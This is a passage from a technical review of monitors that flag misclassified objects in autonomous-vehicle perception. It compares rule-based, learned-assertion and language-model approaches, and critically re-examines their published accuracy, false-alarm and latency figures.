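| Trailer | 12.28 × 2.90 × 3.88 | truck | 6.99 × 2.52 × 2.87 | 8% |
| Construction vehicle | 6.45 × 2.86 × 3.22 | truck | 6.99 × 2.52 × 2.87 | 8% |
| Bicycle | 1.71 × 0.60 × 1.29 | motorcycle | 2.10 × 0.77 × 1.47 | 1% |

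A size rule would easily catch a pedestrian labelled "car" but would rarely catch a construction vehicle labelled "truck", because the average dimensions of those two classes differ by less than 15%, and trucks vary more than that. Only about 17% of random swaps across all classes would be between two of the larger vehicle types (car, truck, bus, trailer and construction vehicle).

Real detectors do confuse these classes. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes a system that located 79.5% of the trailers in its test but scored only 0.009 out of 1 for detecting them as trailers, partly because it often labelled them "truck", in two examples with a confidence of 0.95. Peri and colleagues similarly found that lidar detectors locate rare objects fairly well but often give them the wrong class. They proposed a score that gives partial credit for mistaking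 a child for an adult, because they considered mistaking a child for a car worse.

Real errors are also spread unevenly across classes. On nuScenes, the detector in *MambaFusion* (2026) scores 90.1 out of 100 for cars and 85.6 for traffic cones, but only 32.8 for construction vehicles. The score also depends on finding the object, so it isn't the share of correct labels. Still, a test that scrambles half of all objects, regardless of class, puts most of its errors on cars and pedestrians, and most of those errors are easy to catch.

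The timing of the errors also differs. Gilpin inserted errors one frame at a time and left errors lasting several frames for later work, because they require tracking each object. At Tempe and in the Lyft data, wrong labels often lasted for multiple frames. This does not change how many errors a monitor that judges single frames catches, but it does affect how a car could use the flags. Waiting for a second flag would filter out many brief errors, but a confusion between a trailer and a truck could last as long as the trailer is in view.

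A fairer test would use wrong labels produced by a real detector. Gilpin looked for one among the models entered in the nuScenes competitions, but most were not open source and she found no trained model she could use. Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal presented ADE again in *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) and also left other evaluations of errors for future work. Until someone runs such a test, 93.5% is best read as ADE's score on mostly obvious errors.

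### Inferring a red light from other cars

A monitor can compare an object's label with the behaviour of nearby drivers, rather than comparing the object's size with the usual size for that label. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for two kinds of error, unrecognised red traffic lights and undetected obstacles.

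The system uses six cameras to build an overhead map of the surroundings. A neural network then classifies what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as following its lane, changing lanes or turning at an intersection. If at least two vehicles do the same thing in roughly the same place within 20 seconds, the system treats this as collective behaviour. A separate network uses the front camera image to determine whether a red light applies to the ego vehicle.

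One rule is that the light is red if a group of vehicles is driving straight across an intersection and the ego vehicle isn't among them. Another depends on whether the vehicle at the front of the queue has stopped.

The rule for hidden obstacles has an explicit exception. With simpler names than in the original, it reads:

`hidden_obstacle(Frame) :- group_changes_lane(Frame), \+ known_obstacle(Frame), \+ intersection(Frame).`

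The symbol `\+` means "it cannot be shown that". If several vehicles leave a lane at the same place, the system infers that something is blocking the lane, unless it has already recorded an obstacle or there is an intersection. Drivers often change lanes near an intersection to prepare for a turn, so the system withdraws the conclusion there. This is a default rule, like the one about the mailbox and the hurricane. It needs more exceptions before it can be used on real roads, because drivers also change lanes together before a motorway exit or where a lane ends.

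Unlike a check of individual labels, the obstacle rule can reveal an object that the detector missed, because the object may still affect how other vehicles move. This works only if other vehicles are present and the system has classified their movements correctly. Heavy rain could make the cameras misread both the traffic light and the vehicles, so both sources of evidence would fail.

### Traffic lights in eight simulated recordings

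Kimbrell and colleagues tested the system on recordings from four CARLA towns, with 100 or 200 other vehicles and some bad weather. When the rules and the traffic-light network disagreed, the system used the rules' answer.

The most striking result comes from a rainy recording in Town 1 with 100 vehicles, where the published accuracy rises from 48% to 85%. The 85% is probably a misprint for 95%, because the precision and recall in the same row imply 95% and *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* gives 95% for the same recording. In a Town 4 recording, accuracy rises only from 35% to 41%.

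The published accuracy, precision and recall also let us calculate how many frames had a red light. The last column below shows the accuracy of a program that ignores the cameras and always gives the more common answer.

| Town, vehicles | Frames with a red light | Network alone | With rules | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 100 | 56% | 48% | 85% (probably 95%) | 56% |
| 1, 200 | 24% | 76% | 84% | 76% |
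| 2, 100 | 78% | 24% | 67% | 78% |
| 2, 200 | 50% | 51% | 84% | 50% |
| 3, 100 | 56% | 41% | 55% | 56% |
| 3, 200 | 81% | 26% | 81% | 81% |
| 4, 100 | 68% | 35% | 41% | 68% |
| 4, 200 | 32% | 63% | 69% | 68% |

The network alone was never clearly better than the program that always gives the same answer, and in five of the recordings it was much worse. In the Town 2 recording with 100 vehicles, it recognised only about 5% of the red lights. According to the earlier paper, the weather in the Town 1 recordings was unlike anything in the network's training data, which may explain part of its poor performance.

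Adding the rules improved accuracy in every recording, and in three of them the combined system did clearly better than always giving the same answer. But the detector missed most red lights on its own, so it was much easier to improve than one that is nearly always right.

The rules can also help only when there is a suitable group of vehicles to observe, which would almost never be the case on an empty street at night. When Kimbrell and colleagues scored the rules by themselves, they counted only frames with an intersection and some collective behaviour nearby, and left out the first few frames after a light turned green. According to the earlier paper, the rules were right in every counted frame of the Town 1 recording with 200 vehicles. Over the whole recording, however, the combined system corrected only about a third of the network's errors, because the remaining errors were in frames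 without such a group.

Two vehicles are also a small sample. Kimbrell and colleagues argue that a traffic violation is unlikely when many vehicles cross an intersection. That is a good argument for a long stream of traffic, but two cars might well run a red light one behind the other. If a police officer is directing traffic, the cars' movement may not indicate the colour of the light at all, though it is probably a better guide to what the ego vehicle should do.

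### Obstructions that were always there

In the obstruction test, a stopped vehicle blocked traffic in four recordings from Town 3. The baseline detector identified the obstruction in 23% to 93% of frames, depending largely on whether other vehicles hid it from the cameras. With the rules, the figure was 100% in all four recordings.

The perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy because every frame contained an obstruction. A program that always answered "obstruction" would also have scored 100%, and no program could have raised a false alarm. Kimbrell and colleagues acknowledge that each recording also contained the collective lane change that the rule checks for, so the rule "easily" reached 100%.

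The recordings show that the rule can find an obstacle the cameras can't see. Further recordings of vehicles changing lanes together when no obstacle is present would measure false alarms. Recordings in which an obstacle blocks a lane with no traffic ahead of the ego vehicle would measure how many obstacles the rule misses.

### When the rules should overrule the detector

Kimbrell and colleagues write that their approach will always show an improvement, but that depends on how accurate the rules and the detector are on the frames where both give an answer. A traffic light here is either red or not red, so if the system always prefers the rules, its accuracy on those frames is the accuracy of the rules. Kimbrell and colleagues put that accuracy at around 95%, and as low as 70% in some cases. If a better detector were right 99% of the time on the same frames, preferring the rules would add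 errors.

One suggested solution is to flag disagreements between the rules and the detector instead of changing the label, either by giving a warning or by having the perception system check again. Another is to run the rules only when the detector is uncertain. The detector is probably less accurate on those frames, so the rules are more likely to be right when the two disagree. Running the rules less often also saves computing time.

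To measure uncertainty, their networks estimate an amount of evidence α for each class as well as the probabilities. With C classes, epistemic uncertainty is:

u = C ÷ (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_C)

For example, evidence of 9 for "red" and 1 for "not red" gives a 90% probability of red and an uncertainty of 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. Evidence of 90 and 10 gives the same probability, but the uncertainty falls to 0.02. The system uses this measure for unfamiliar obstacles. For traffic lights, it uses aleatoric uncertainty, which is higher when the largest class probability is lower. Both measures need only one run of the network, which avoids the delay of the repeated runs described in Ferreira and colleagues' survey.

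In the traffic-light test, Kimbrell and colleagues added noise to the detector and ran the rules only on frames where its uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

| Town | Accuracy, network alone | Accuracy, with rules | Red lights recognised, network alone | Red lights recognised, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 96% | 61% | 99% |
| 2 | 61% | 83% | 58% | 82% |
| 3 | 62% | 84% | 42% | 77% |
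| 5 | 79% | 94% | 79% | 94% |

Precision stayed the same or rose slightly in all four towns, so the system did not find the extra red lights by calling more green lights red. These results are more convincing than those from the first test because the baseline was better and the rules ran on far fewer frames.

The added noise made the test easier in one respect, because it tended to make the network uncertain as well as wrong. Many real errors come with high confidence, such as the trailers labelled "truck" at 0.95. A system that used that score to decide when to run its rules would probably never check those labels. A smaller problem is that Kimbrell and colleagues set the threshold as a percentage of the average uncertainty over the whole recording, which a moving car can't know in advance, though a running average might work instead.

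Kimbrell and colleagues also tested the system with animals on the road, which were absent from the training data. The baseline never detected one, but its accuracy was still 93% in Town 3 and 94% in Town 4 because few frames contained an animal directly ahead. With the rules, accuracy rose to about 95% and 96%, and there were no false alarms, but recall was only 0.29 in Town 3 and 0.33 in Town 4. They attribute the misses to the uncertainty estimate, which did not trigger the rules in every frame with an animal.

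The number of frames with animals must have been small, since two out of seven would give a recall of 0.29. Recall per frame is also an imperfect measure for braking, because a car could avoid an animal that the system flagged in only a third of frames if the first flag came early enough. Kimbrell and colleagues don't report how far away the animals were when the system first flagged them.

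## Language models as the source of common sense

Kimbrell and colleagues wrote separate rules for red lights and hidden obstacles, and left rules for all other kinds of misclassification to future research. A language model might remove much of the need to write such rules. It is a neural network that learns a great deal of everyday knowledge by learning to predict text, so nobody has to enter that knowledge as facts or rules. A monitor can describe a scene to the model and ask whether anything in it is odd. A vision-language model also accepts images, so the monitor can send it the camera image itself.

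Most of this research is about semantic anomalies, which are familiar objects in a misleading arrangement, such as traffic lights on a truck or a stop sign on a billboard. Every label in such a scene may be correct, so a monitor that detects semantic anomalies well can still be poor at detecting wrong labels.

### Four questions about each object

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, built the monitor that later work started from. Twice a second, it goes through three steps:

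1. OWL-ViT, an object detector, searches the camera image for phrases from a prepared list, which pairs objects with places ("near the road", "on the bridge"). It is an open-vocabulary detector, so an engineer can add a class by typing its name.
2. A program inserts the phrases that OWL-ViT found into a fixed prompt.
3. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a language model from 2022, answers four questions about each object and then classifies the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

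The questions are whether the object is common on the road, whether it can influence the vehicle, whether the vehicle can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. In one of the prompt's three worked examples, a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon counts as an anomaly because the car might mistake the balloon for a green light.

They tested the monitor in CARLA, on ordinary drives and on drives with a planted anomaly.

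| Scenario | Anomalies caught | Normal observations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop signs | none present | 9% |
| Ordinary traffic lights | none present | 46% |
| Stop sign on a billboard or poster | 94% | 14% |
| Traffic light on a truck | 84% | 20% |
| Strange object, such as an elephant or a boat | 100% | 7% |
| All scenarios | 92% | 22% |
| All scenarios, with perfect object descriptions | 100% | 8% |

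At two observations a second, a false-alarm rate of 22% means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds. Many of these came from OWL-ViT, which sometimes reported that a real stop sign was a picture on a billboard when there was no billboard. With perfect descriptions from the simulator, false alarms fell to about one every six seconds, which is still far too many for a flag that triggers braking.

The detection rate is also less impressive than it looks, because an anomaly counted as caught if the monitor raised a flag at any moment while it was in view, whereas each normal observation was scored separately. On the drives with anomalies, the monitor flagged 12% of normal observations. A program that flagged 12% of observations at random would catch about 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. The result with perfect descriptions is much harder to attribute to chance, because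 the monitor caught all 50 anomalies while flagging only 5% of normal observations on those drives.

### Wrong labels went unnoticed

Another of their tests is closer to a label monitor's task. It measured how often each method raised a flag on the ordinary drives when the object detector had drawn a bad box or chosen the wrong class. The language model flagged 9% of these errors and 42% of correct outputs, so an output it flagged was less likely to be wrong than one it did not flag. SCOD, a method that estimates the detector's uncertainty, caught 80% of the errors with a similar false-alarm rate of 46%. The language model did better on semantic anomalies, of which SCOD caught only 30%.

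The test was somewhat unfair to the language model because its prompt contained OWL-ViT's descriptions instead of the labels from the detector under test, whose errors the model was supposed to find. The prompt also left out sizes and speeds, so the model could not reject a "traffic cone" label on an object as tall as an adult. A better test would give a language model the vehicle's own object list, including the measurements.

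### A fast check that calls a slow one

A large language model can take longer to answer than a car has to react. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time spent on a diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis should prevent. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) reports delays measured using a small onboard computer that sent its queries to the GPT models over a network. The last column shows how far a car travels during each delay at 45 mph, the approximate speed of the Uber vehicle in Tempe.

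| Step | Average time | Distance at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT finds the objects | 0.025 s | 0.5 m |
| MPNet, a small model, computes an embedding | 0.028 s | 0.6 m |
| Mistral, a larger model, computes an embedding | 0.32 s | 6 m |
| GPT-3.5 reasons in text | 3.1 s | 62 m |
| GPT-4 reasons in text | 18.9 s | 380 m |

If a monitor had queried GPT-4 when the Tempe labels first changed back, 4.2 seconds before impact, the answer would have arrived almost 15 seconds after the crash.

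One solution has two stages. Before deployment, a program turns descriptions of the vehicle's normal experience into embeddings and stores them. While the vehicle is moving, the fast stage computes the embedding of the current scene and compares it with the most similar stored ones. If the scene is less familiar than 95% of the stored experience, the fast stage triggers the slow stage, in which a large model reasons about whether the anomaly is dangerous and chooses a response.

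The planner always keeps at least one escape plan available, such as landing a drone in an open field. After the fast stage raises a flag, the planner makes only moves that keep the available escape plans possible until the slow model's deadline. In practice, the vehicle usually slows down. Uber's action suppression also introduced a wait, but the car did nothing useful during it. Here a false alarm causes a brief slowdown instead of an emergency stop, so the system can tolerate more of them from the fast stage.

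Sinha and colleagues prove that an escape plan always remains available if the language model's slow answer arrives on time and the vehicle moves as the planner's model predicts. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, their planner always got the drone to the recovery area that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the delay did so in 23% of scenarios. They did not test their planner on a car, which would travel faster and have fewer escape routes.

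The driving tests covered only anomaly detection, in the CARLA scenarios from 2023. The fast stage with Mistral caught 95% of anomalies and flagged 5% of normal observations, while GPT-4 caught 74% and flagged 19%. But Mistral received perfect object lists from the simulator, while GPT-4 received lists from OWL-ViT that contained mistakes. A version that computed embeddings directly from camera images caught 86% of anomalies with a 5% false alarm rate. When its stored experience came only from routes where no anomaly ever appeared, its false alarm rate rose to 57%, because it flagged streets that merely looked new.

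The fast stage in effect applies a version of the no-support definition, flagging whatever its stored experience doesn't cover. The slow stage then determines which of the flagged cases are dangerous. This worked fairly well in a text-only test about air taxis, where GPT-4 called for an intervention in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

### Judging the image directly

Three later studies give the image or video to a vision-language model. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) used photographs from CODA, a collection of unusual scenes from real roads. As a baseline, they asked a model whether the scene was anomalous. Their own method, SAVANT, first prompts for separate descriptions of the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the environment. The model then receives the image with all four descriptions and gives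 a verdict.

SAVANT needs five queries and takes about 18 seconds with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Brusnicki and colleagues also used it to produce data for training a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that gives the verdict in a single step. Gemini labelled 9,640 images, and two people reviewed and corrected about half of them.

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, cut the processing time of a 7-billion-parameter Nvidia model from about 25 seconds per frame to about half a second, mainly by using more efficient software and lower-precision numbers. They tested it on video clips from practice material for the British driving theory test.

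*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) describes a monitor that judges what a car does in an odd scene. A vision-language model receives all but the last 2.5 seconds of a video clip and predicts whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with the car's actual motion. In one clip, a stop sign appears on an overhead billboard. The model predicted "continue", but the car braked from about 45 mph to a standstill, so the monitor flagged the stop. A video-generating model made all 235 clips from written scenarios, some based on real incidents.

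| Monitor | Test material | Anomalies caught | Normal cases flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one question | road photographs | 62% | about 16% | 2.6 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with SAVANT | road photographs | 90% | about 14% | 17.8 s |
| Small model trained on SAVANT's labels | road photographs | 91% | about 3% | 0.08 s |
| Nvidia model, made faster | theory-test clips | 77% | 47% | 0.5 s |
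| Video only, one question | generated clips | 54% | 7% | 61.8 s |
| Expected action compared with motion | generated clips | 77% | 12% | 46.9 s |

The small trained model has by far the best combination of accuracy and speed. Its 94% accuracy beat every larger model in the comparison, including GPT-5 at 83%, though stronger general models have appeared since. Gemini generated the initial labels for both training and testing, so part of the score may reflect agreement with Gemini's errors that human reviewers missed. Half of the test images were anomalous. If one image in 100 were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of the model's flags would be correct. At one in 1,000, about 3% would be correct.

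Runwal and colleagues set a goal of at least 80% precision and conclude that their system meets it, citing a figure of 83%. That figure comes from a test on photographs of road damage, 79% of which were anomalous, so flagging every image would have given 79% precision. On the video clips, which are much closer to the intended use, precision was 38%.

Their video test also shows that a change made for speed can cause a monitor to miss most hazards without lowering its accuracy. Storing the model's parameters in a particular 4-bit format cut the share of hazards it caught from 77% to 11%. Accuracy rose from 60% to 69% because the compressed model usually answered "normal" and most cases were normal.

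Adejumo and colleagues report that a nearly identical version of their monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the lane. Failures to react are usually more dangerous. The monitor had a median delay of 47 seconds on a data-centre processor, which makes it more suitable for reviewing recordings than for use in a moving car.

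### When a car's reasons don't match its path

Some recent driving models output a short written reason along with the path they plan to follow. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a monitor can detect when the two don't match. Their monitor checks plans, not object labels, so it would accept a plan to slow down for a "pedestrian" as long as the reason mentioned slowing down, even if the object was something else.

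The study used 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Human annotators rejected 50 of the reasons as unreliable. Of these, 43 misdescribed the scene, for example by citing a vehicle directly ahead that was actually in the next lane. These errors are the most like wrong object labels, but the monitor was tested only on the other 100 pairs, so it never had to detect them.

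In 26 of the 100 pairs of stated manoeuvre and path, the path did not carry out the manoeuvre. The best monitor used Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, as the judge. It caught 21 of the 26 and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 consistent pairs, for an F1 score of 0.82. The same judge scored only 0.61 when the monitor described the path with raw coordinates alone. In one example, the car nudged left within its lane while the road curved right, so it ended up 6.58 metres to the right of its original heading. The judge flagged this as a contradiction until the monitor also gave it the car's distance from the centre of the lane.

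The monitor was less precise as a warning of danger. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. In 14 of those 18, the path did differ from the stated reason, but the difference was harmless.

Alpamayo can produce a new plan every tenth of a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a judge that writes out its reasoning, took 3.75 seconds per plan and had an F1 of 0.78. A model that outputs only probabilities took 0.1 seconds, but its F1 was 0.65. Yu and colleagues do not report a delay for Opus 5.5.

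### Breadth, and what the description leaves out

The best argument for language models is how much they cover. The prompt that Elhafsi and colleagues used had three worked examples and no rule about elephants, yet the monitor flagged every elephant, boat and airplane. Gilpin's monitor, by contrast, needed hand-written exceptions and depended on the quality of ConceptNet's links. A language model can also use context without a separate exception for each case, so it can treat a traffic light as normal at an intersection and anomalous on a truck.

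A language model's broad knowledge is only useful if the model gets an adequate description of the scene. OWL-ViT's phrase "house on the sidewalk" meant a house beside the sidewalk, but the language model interpreted it literally and flagged it as implausible. Giving the model the image avoids such ambiguities, but then the model can make perception errors of its own.

One such error is hallucination, which *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines as plausible-sounding detail that has no basis in the image. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that vision-language models often describe an essential part of an object as visible after someone has removed it from the picture. A monitor built on such a model may report what a scene normally contains and miss the departures it is meant to detect.

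The proposed remedies are partial. *A Low-Rank Method* suggests comparing a model's statements with detailed maps, traffic rules or earlier sensor data, but notes that few researchers have explored such fixes for driving. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, propose a procedure for comparing models before deployment. That can help an engineer choose a model that invents fewer objects, but it can't detect an invented object while the vehicle is driving. A monitor that can only flag objects already on the perception module's list would at least not add imaginary ones.

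### Verdicts that change with the wording

Elhafsi and colleagues found that listing the same objects in a different order could reverse a model's verdict. Newer models may be less sensitive to order, but other changes in wording can also affect results. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) tested a system that finds the object matching a phrase. In more than 55% of images, the system chose different objects for phrases with overlapping meanings. Combining several phrasings, a common remedy, sometimes made the results worse.

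A designer can make the monitor repeatable by keeping the prompt's wording fixed and always listing the objects in the same order, but a small change in the scene, such as one more parked car, still changes the prompt. Shortening the prompt to save time is also risky. When Runwal and colleagues cut theirs to a minimum, the model stopped using the required answer format, and their program couldn't interpret any of the answers.

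Another option is to replace the model's stated verdict with a calibrated score. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) computes a score from a model's internal representations and sets the alarm threshold using similar past cases with known outcomes. In CARLA scenarios new to the monitor, this raised the share of unsafe cases covered from about 5% to 90% for one model and from 39% to 88% for another. The size of the gain suggests that a plain yes-or-no answer can leave out much of the information a model has. However, the method checks planned paths rather than object labels, and its statistical guarantee is weaker in practice because successive video frames resemble each other.

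### Errors in common

A language model and a detector are both neural networks, so their errors may not be independent. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found substantial correlations between the errors of different models, particularly those that shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. A more capable model would therefore make fewer mistakes as a monitor, but the rest might be harder to catch by comparing models.

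Models may share more of their failures when their input is bad. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) compared 14 multimodal models. The average overlap between two models' failures was 0.17 on clean inputs and 0.49 on the most heavily corrupted ones, on a scale where 1 means that both fail on exactly the same examples. Some of that rise is expected because models that fail more often share more failures by chance. The rise still matters because a monitor is needed most in conditions such as fog and glare, when its camera image may be as poor as the detector's.

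The remedy is to give the language model evidence from a source other than the camera, such as lidar measurements or a map. In *Drive the Thoughts*, the judge receives the path and the lane geometry as numbers, without the camera image. It therefore can't repeat or correct visual mistakes, so people had to remove the reasons that misdescribed the scene.

### A reason without a rule

A language model's explanation does not necessarily reflect what determined its answer, unlike the explanations from Gilpin's rule-based monitor. In one failure that Elhafsi and colleagues describe, the model accepted a stop sign on a billboard as normal, explaining that the vehicle "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". That reason sounds sensible, but it can't have been the whole cause, because reordering the object list reversed the verdict.

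Errors are also harder to repair in a language model. An engineer can delete a false link from ConceptNet, and Kimbrell and colleagues point out that they can adjust their rules without changing the neural networks underneath. To correct a language model, the engineer has to change the prompt or retrain it, then test again for new errors elsewhere.

Adejumo and colleagues make part of the decision traceable. Their vision-language model supplies the expected action, and a short table lists the motions compatible with it. For example, "stop" is compatible with a car that stopped or waited, but not with one that only slowed down. They also had the model apply the table, which it did correctly in 180 of 181 cases, although a few lines of ordinary code would get all of them right. The model still produces the expected action without a rule.

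A language model could instead propose constraints before the car drives, for engineers to check and a simple program to apply. That would remove the delay and tie every flag to a specific rule, but the monitor would miss situations that neither the model nor the engineers had thought of. None of these studies tested this approach.

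## Recorded driving data: what constraints catch in real detector output

Engineers can also write constraints by hand, without a language model or a network of concepts. Those who work with a detector soon notice which mistakes it keeps making, and they can check for them with a few lines of code. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) call such a check a model assertion, which is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means it flags no error.

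The researchers wrote four assertions for vehicle detection, each under 60 lines long, and ran them on night-time street video and on nuScenes. All the errors were the detectors' own, whereas Gilpin's test used scrambled labels. For each assertion, they picked 50 flags at random and checked by hand whether the detector was wrong.

| Assertion | What triggers it | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
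| flicker | an object disappears and soon returns | 96% |
| appear | an object has no other detections in nearby frames | 88% |
| multibox | three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| agree | no camera box overlaps a lidar box projected onto the image | 98% |

In the remaining flicker and appear cases, the detector was right but the program had linked boxes wrongly between frames. Some of the errors had higher confidence scores than 94% of all boxes, so a monitor that flagged only low-confidence boxes would have missed them.

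This precision is far higher than Gilpin's monitor could reach at a realistic error rate, but the detectors were also much worse than current ones. The camera detector's mean average precision, a standard score out of 100 for both finding and naming objects, was 34.4 on the street video and 10.6 on nuScenes. When a detector makes that many mistakes, most oddities in its output are mistakes. A better detector would flicker less, but cars would still pass behind lampposts just as often, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

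The hand check also didn't measure misses, but a separate test did, using human labels. Kang and colleagues bought labels for 1,000 random frames of the street video from Scale AI, a labelling company, and found that 32 of the 469 boxes had the wrong class. An assertion that an object should keep the same label from frame to frame caught 4 of the 32. With so few errors, the true share caught could be anywhere from about 4% to 29%, which is still low. A person who mistakes a van for a truck will probably do so again in the next frame, so the labels still match, and the assertion had nothing to compare when an object appeared in only one of the sampled frames.

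The assertions were useful for retraining. When the detector briefly lost a car, the program filled in the missing box from the surrounding frames and used the result as a training example. Retraining on these examples raised the detector's score on the street video from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels. If a developer does this regularly, the assertion should catch fewer and fewer errors once the detector is in a car.

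### Learned sizes and speeds

In a hand-written rule, someone has to choose limits such as how tall a pedestrian can be. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) presents Fixy, a program that learns these limits from existing labels. For each class, Fixy estimates how common every box volume and speed is, then scores a track by averaging the logarithms of those likelihoods.

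In their worked example, a detector reports a truck in two frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. If the likelihoods are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is:

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) ÷ 3 = −1.17

The number means little by itself, because Fixy only uses it to rank tracks against each other.

This is close to the probability definition of an implausible label, but Fixy leaves out how common the class is, so it doesn't score a construction vehicle lower for being rare. Volume is a fairly coarse measure. It should expose a pedestrian labelled "traffic cone", because with the average dimensions in *Real-Aug*, a pedestrian's box has nearly five times the volume of a traffic cone's. But construction vehicles and trucks are as hard to tell apart by volume as by their individual dimensions.

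The researchers ran Fixy on a lidar detector's output for five scenes recorded by Lyft to look for detector errors. They first removed every error that the flicker, appear and multibox assertions had found, then checked the ten most suspicious tracks in each scene. Of these, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% when they picked predictions with borderline confidence. Some of the errors had detector confidence as high as 95%. A typical error was a box that overlapped itself from frame to frame, and so never flickered, but changed in an unlikely way.

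The 82% covers both misplaced boxes and wrong classes, so it is unclear how many wrong labels Fixy found. It also measures the precision of a ranking, which has a top ten even when the detector has made no mistakes. A monitor in a car would instead need a fixed threshold and would have to judge a track before it was complete. Computing time would be less of an obstacle, since Fixy processed a 15-second scene in under five seconds on one processor core.

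Fixy can also look for objects that human labellers missed, by searching for tracks that a detector reports with typical sizes and speeds but that have no human-drawn box. In the Lyft data, 69% of its top ten suggestions were real omissions. For a hand-written consistency assertion, the figure was 39% when the researchers sorted its flags by the detector's confidence and 32% in random order. The researchers also exhaustively audited one 15-second scene from another dataset, where Fixy found 18 of 24 missing tracks. In that dataset, the company's own auditors had also overlooked an unlabelled motorcycle that was close to the car and visible for less than a second.

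These omissions affect how far we can trust any test on recorded data. Kang and colleagues found missing labels in 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes they examined, even though a commercial company had produced the labels. If a tester treats such labels as the truth, a correct detection of an unlabelled truck counts as a detector error, and a monitor that accepts the detection is scored as having missed that error.

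### Labels that cannot go together

The most direct evidence on conflicting labels comes from Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*. They worked with 22 videos, each about eight minutes long, from a car driving in Oxford. A box in these videos can have several labels at once, which describe what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. There are 41 labels in all, and the researchers wrote 243 requirements for how they may combine. One of them reads:

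¬RedTL ∨ ¬GreenTL

A traffic light can't be both red and green. This is one of 214 requirements that each rule out a pair of labels. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives another as "A motorbike cannot be a bus". Most of the remaining requirements, those that don't just rule out a pair, connect an action with the things that can perform it. For example, whatever is crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Two other requirements are that every box must have at least one agent label and that every agent except a traffic light must have a location label.

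The researchers kept a requirement only if every human label in the dataset satisfied it. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which Uber's software had wrongly assumed in Tempe. They also had to drop the rule that nothing moves both toward and away from the car, because some human labels mistakenly marked objects as doing both. The remaining requirements still allow only about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

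Six detectors, all trained on the videos, broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions. All six sometimes labeled a traffic light both red and green, even though their training data contained no such contradiction.

But contradictions probably account for only a small part of the 90%. Most violations probably occurred because the detector gave a box too few labels. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two requirements, the ones that demand an agent and a location, and the detectors broke about two per prediction on average. Raising the confidence threshold removes labels, which should make contradictions rarer, yet the share of predictions with a violation rose from about 90% to 99%. Giunchiglia and colleagues plot the share of predictions with a violation, the average number of violations and the share of requirements ever broken, but none of these measures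 separates missing labels from contradictory ones.

The kind of contradiction that appears also depends on the type of detector. These six score each label separately, so "red" and "green" can both pass the threshold. A detector that picks one class for each box can't call the same box a car and a pedestrian. Its contradictions appear between overlapping boxes, which the multibox assertion looks for, or over time, as in Tempe.

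### Consistent but still wrong

A monitor that finds a contradiction can flag it or try to repair it. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried repairing contradictions with a standard logic solver, which looked for the changes to the detector's labels that would satisfy every requirement with the lowest total penalty. The solver took at most about a millisecond per prediction.

Which label is removed depends on the cost assigned to each change. Suppose the detector scores a traffic light 0.9 for red and 0.6 for green, and both scores pass the threshold. If every change has the same cost, removing "red" is as good a solution as removing "green". The researchers therefore also tried a cost that multiplies the detector's confidence in a label by its past accuracy on that label. If its past accuracy is the same for both colours, removing "green" now has the lower cost.

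The table gives mean average precision for two of the six detectors. It also includes a version trained with a penalty for breaking requirements.

| Treatment | RCGRU | RCN | Predictions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.78 | 29.64 | over 90% |
| Change as few labels as possible | 30.56 | 29.39 | none |
| Change the least reliable labels | 30.78 | 29.82 | none |
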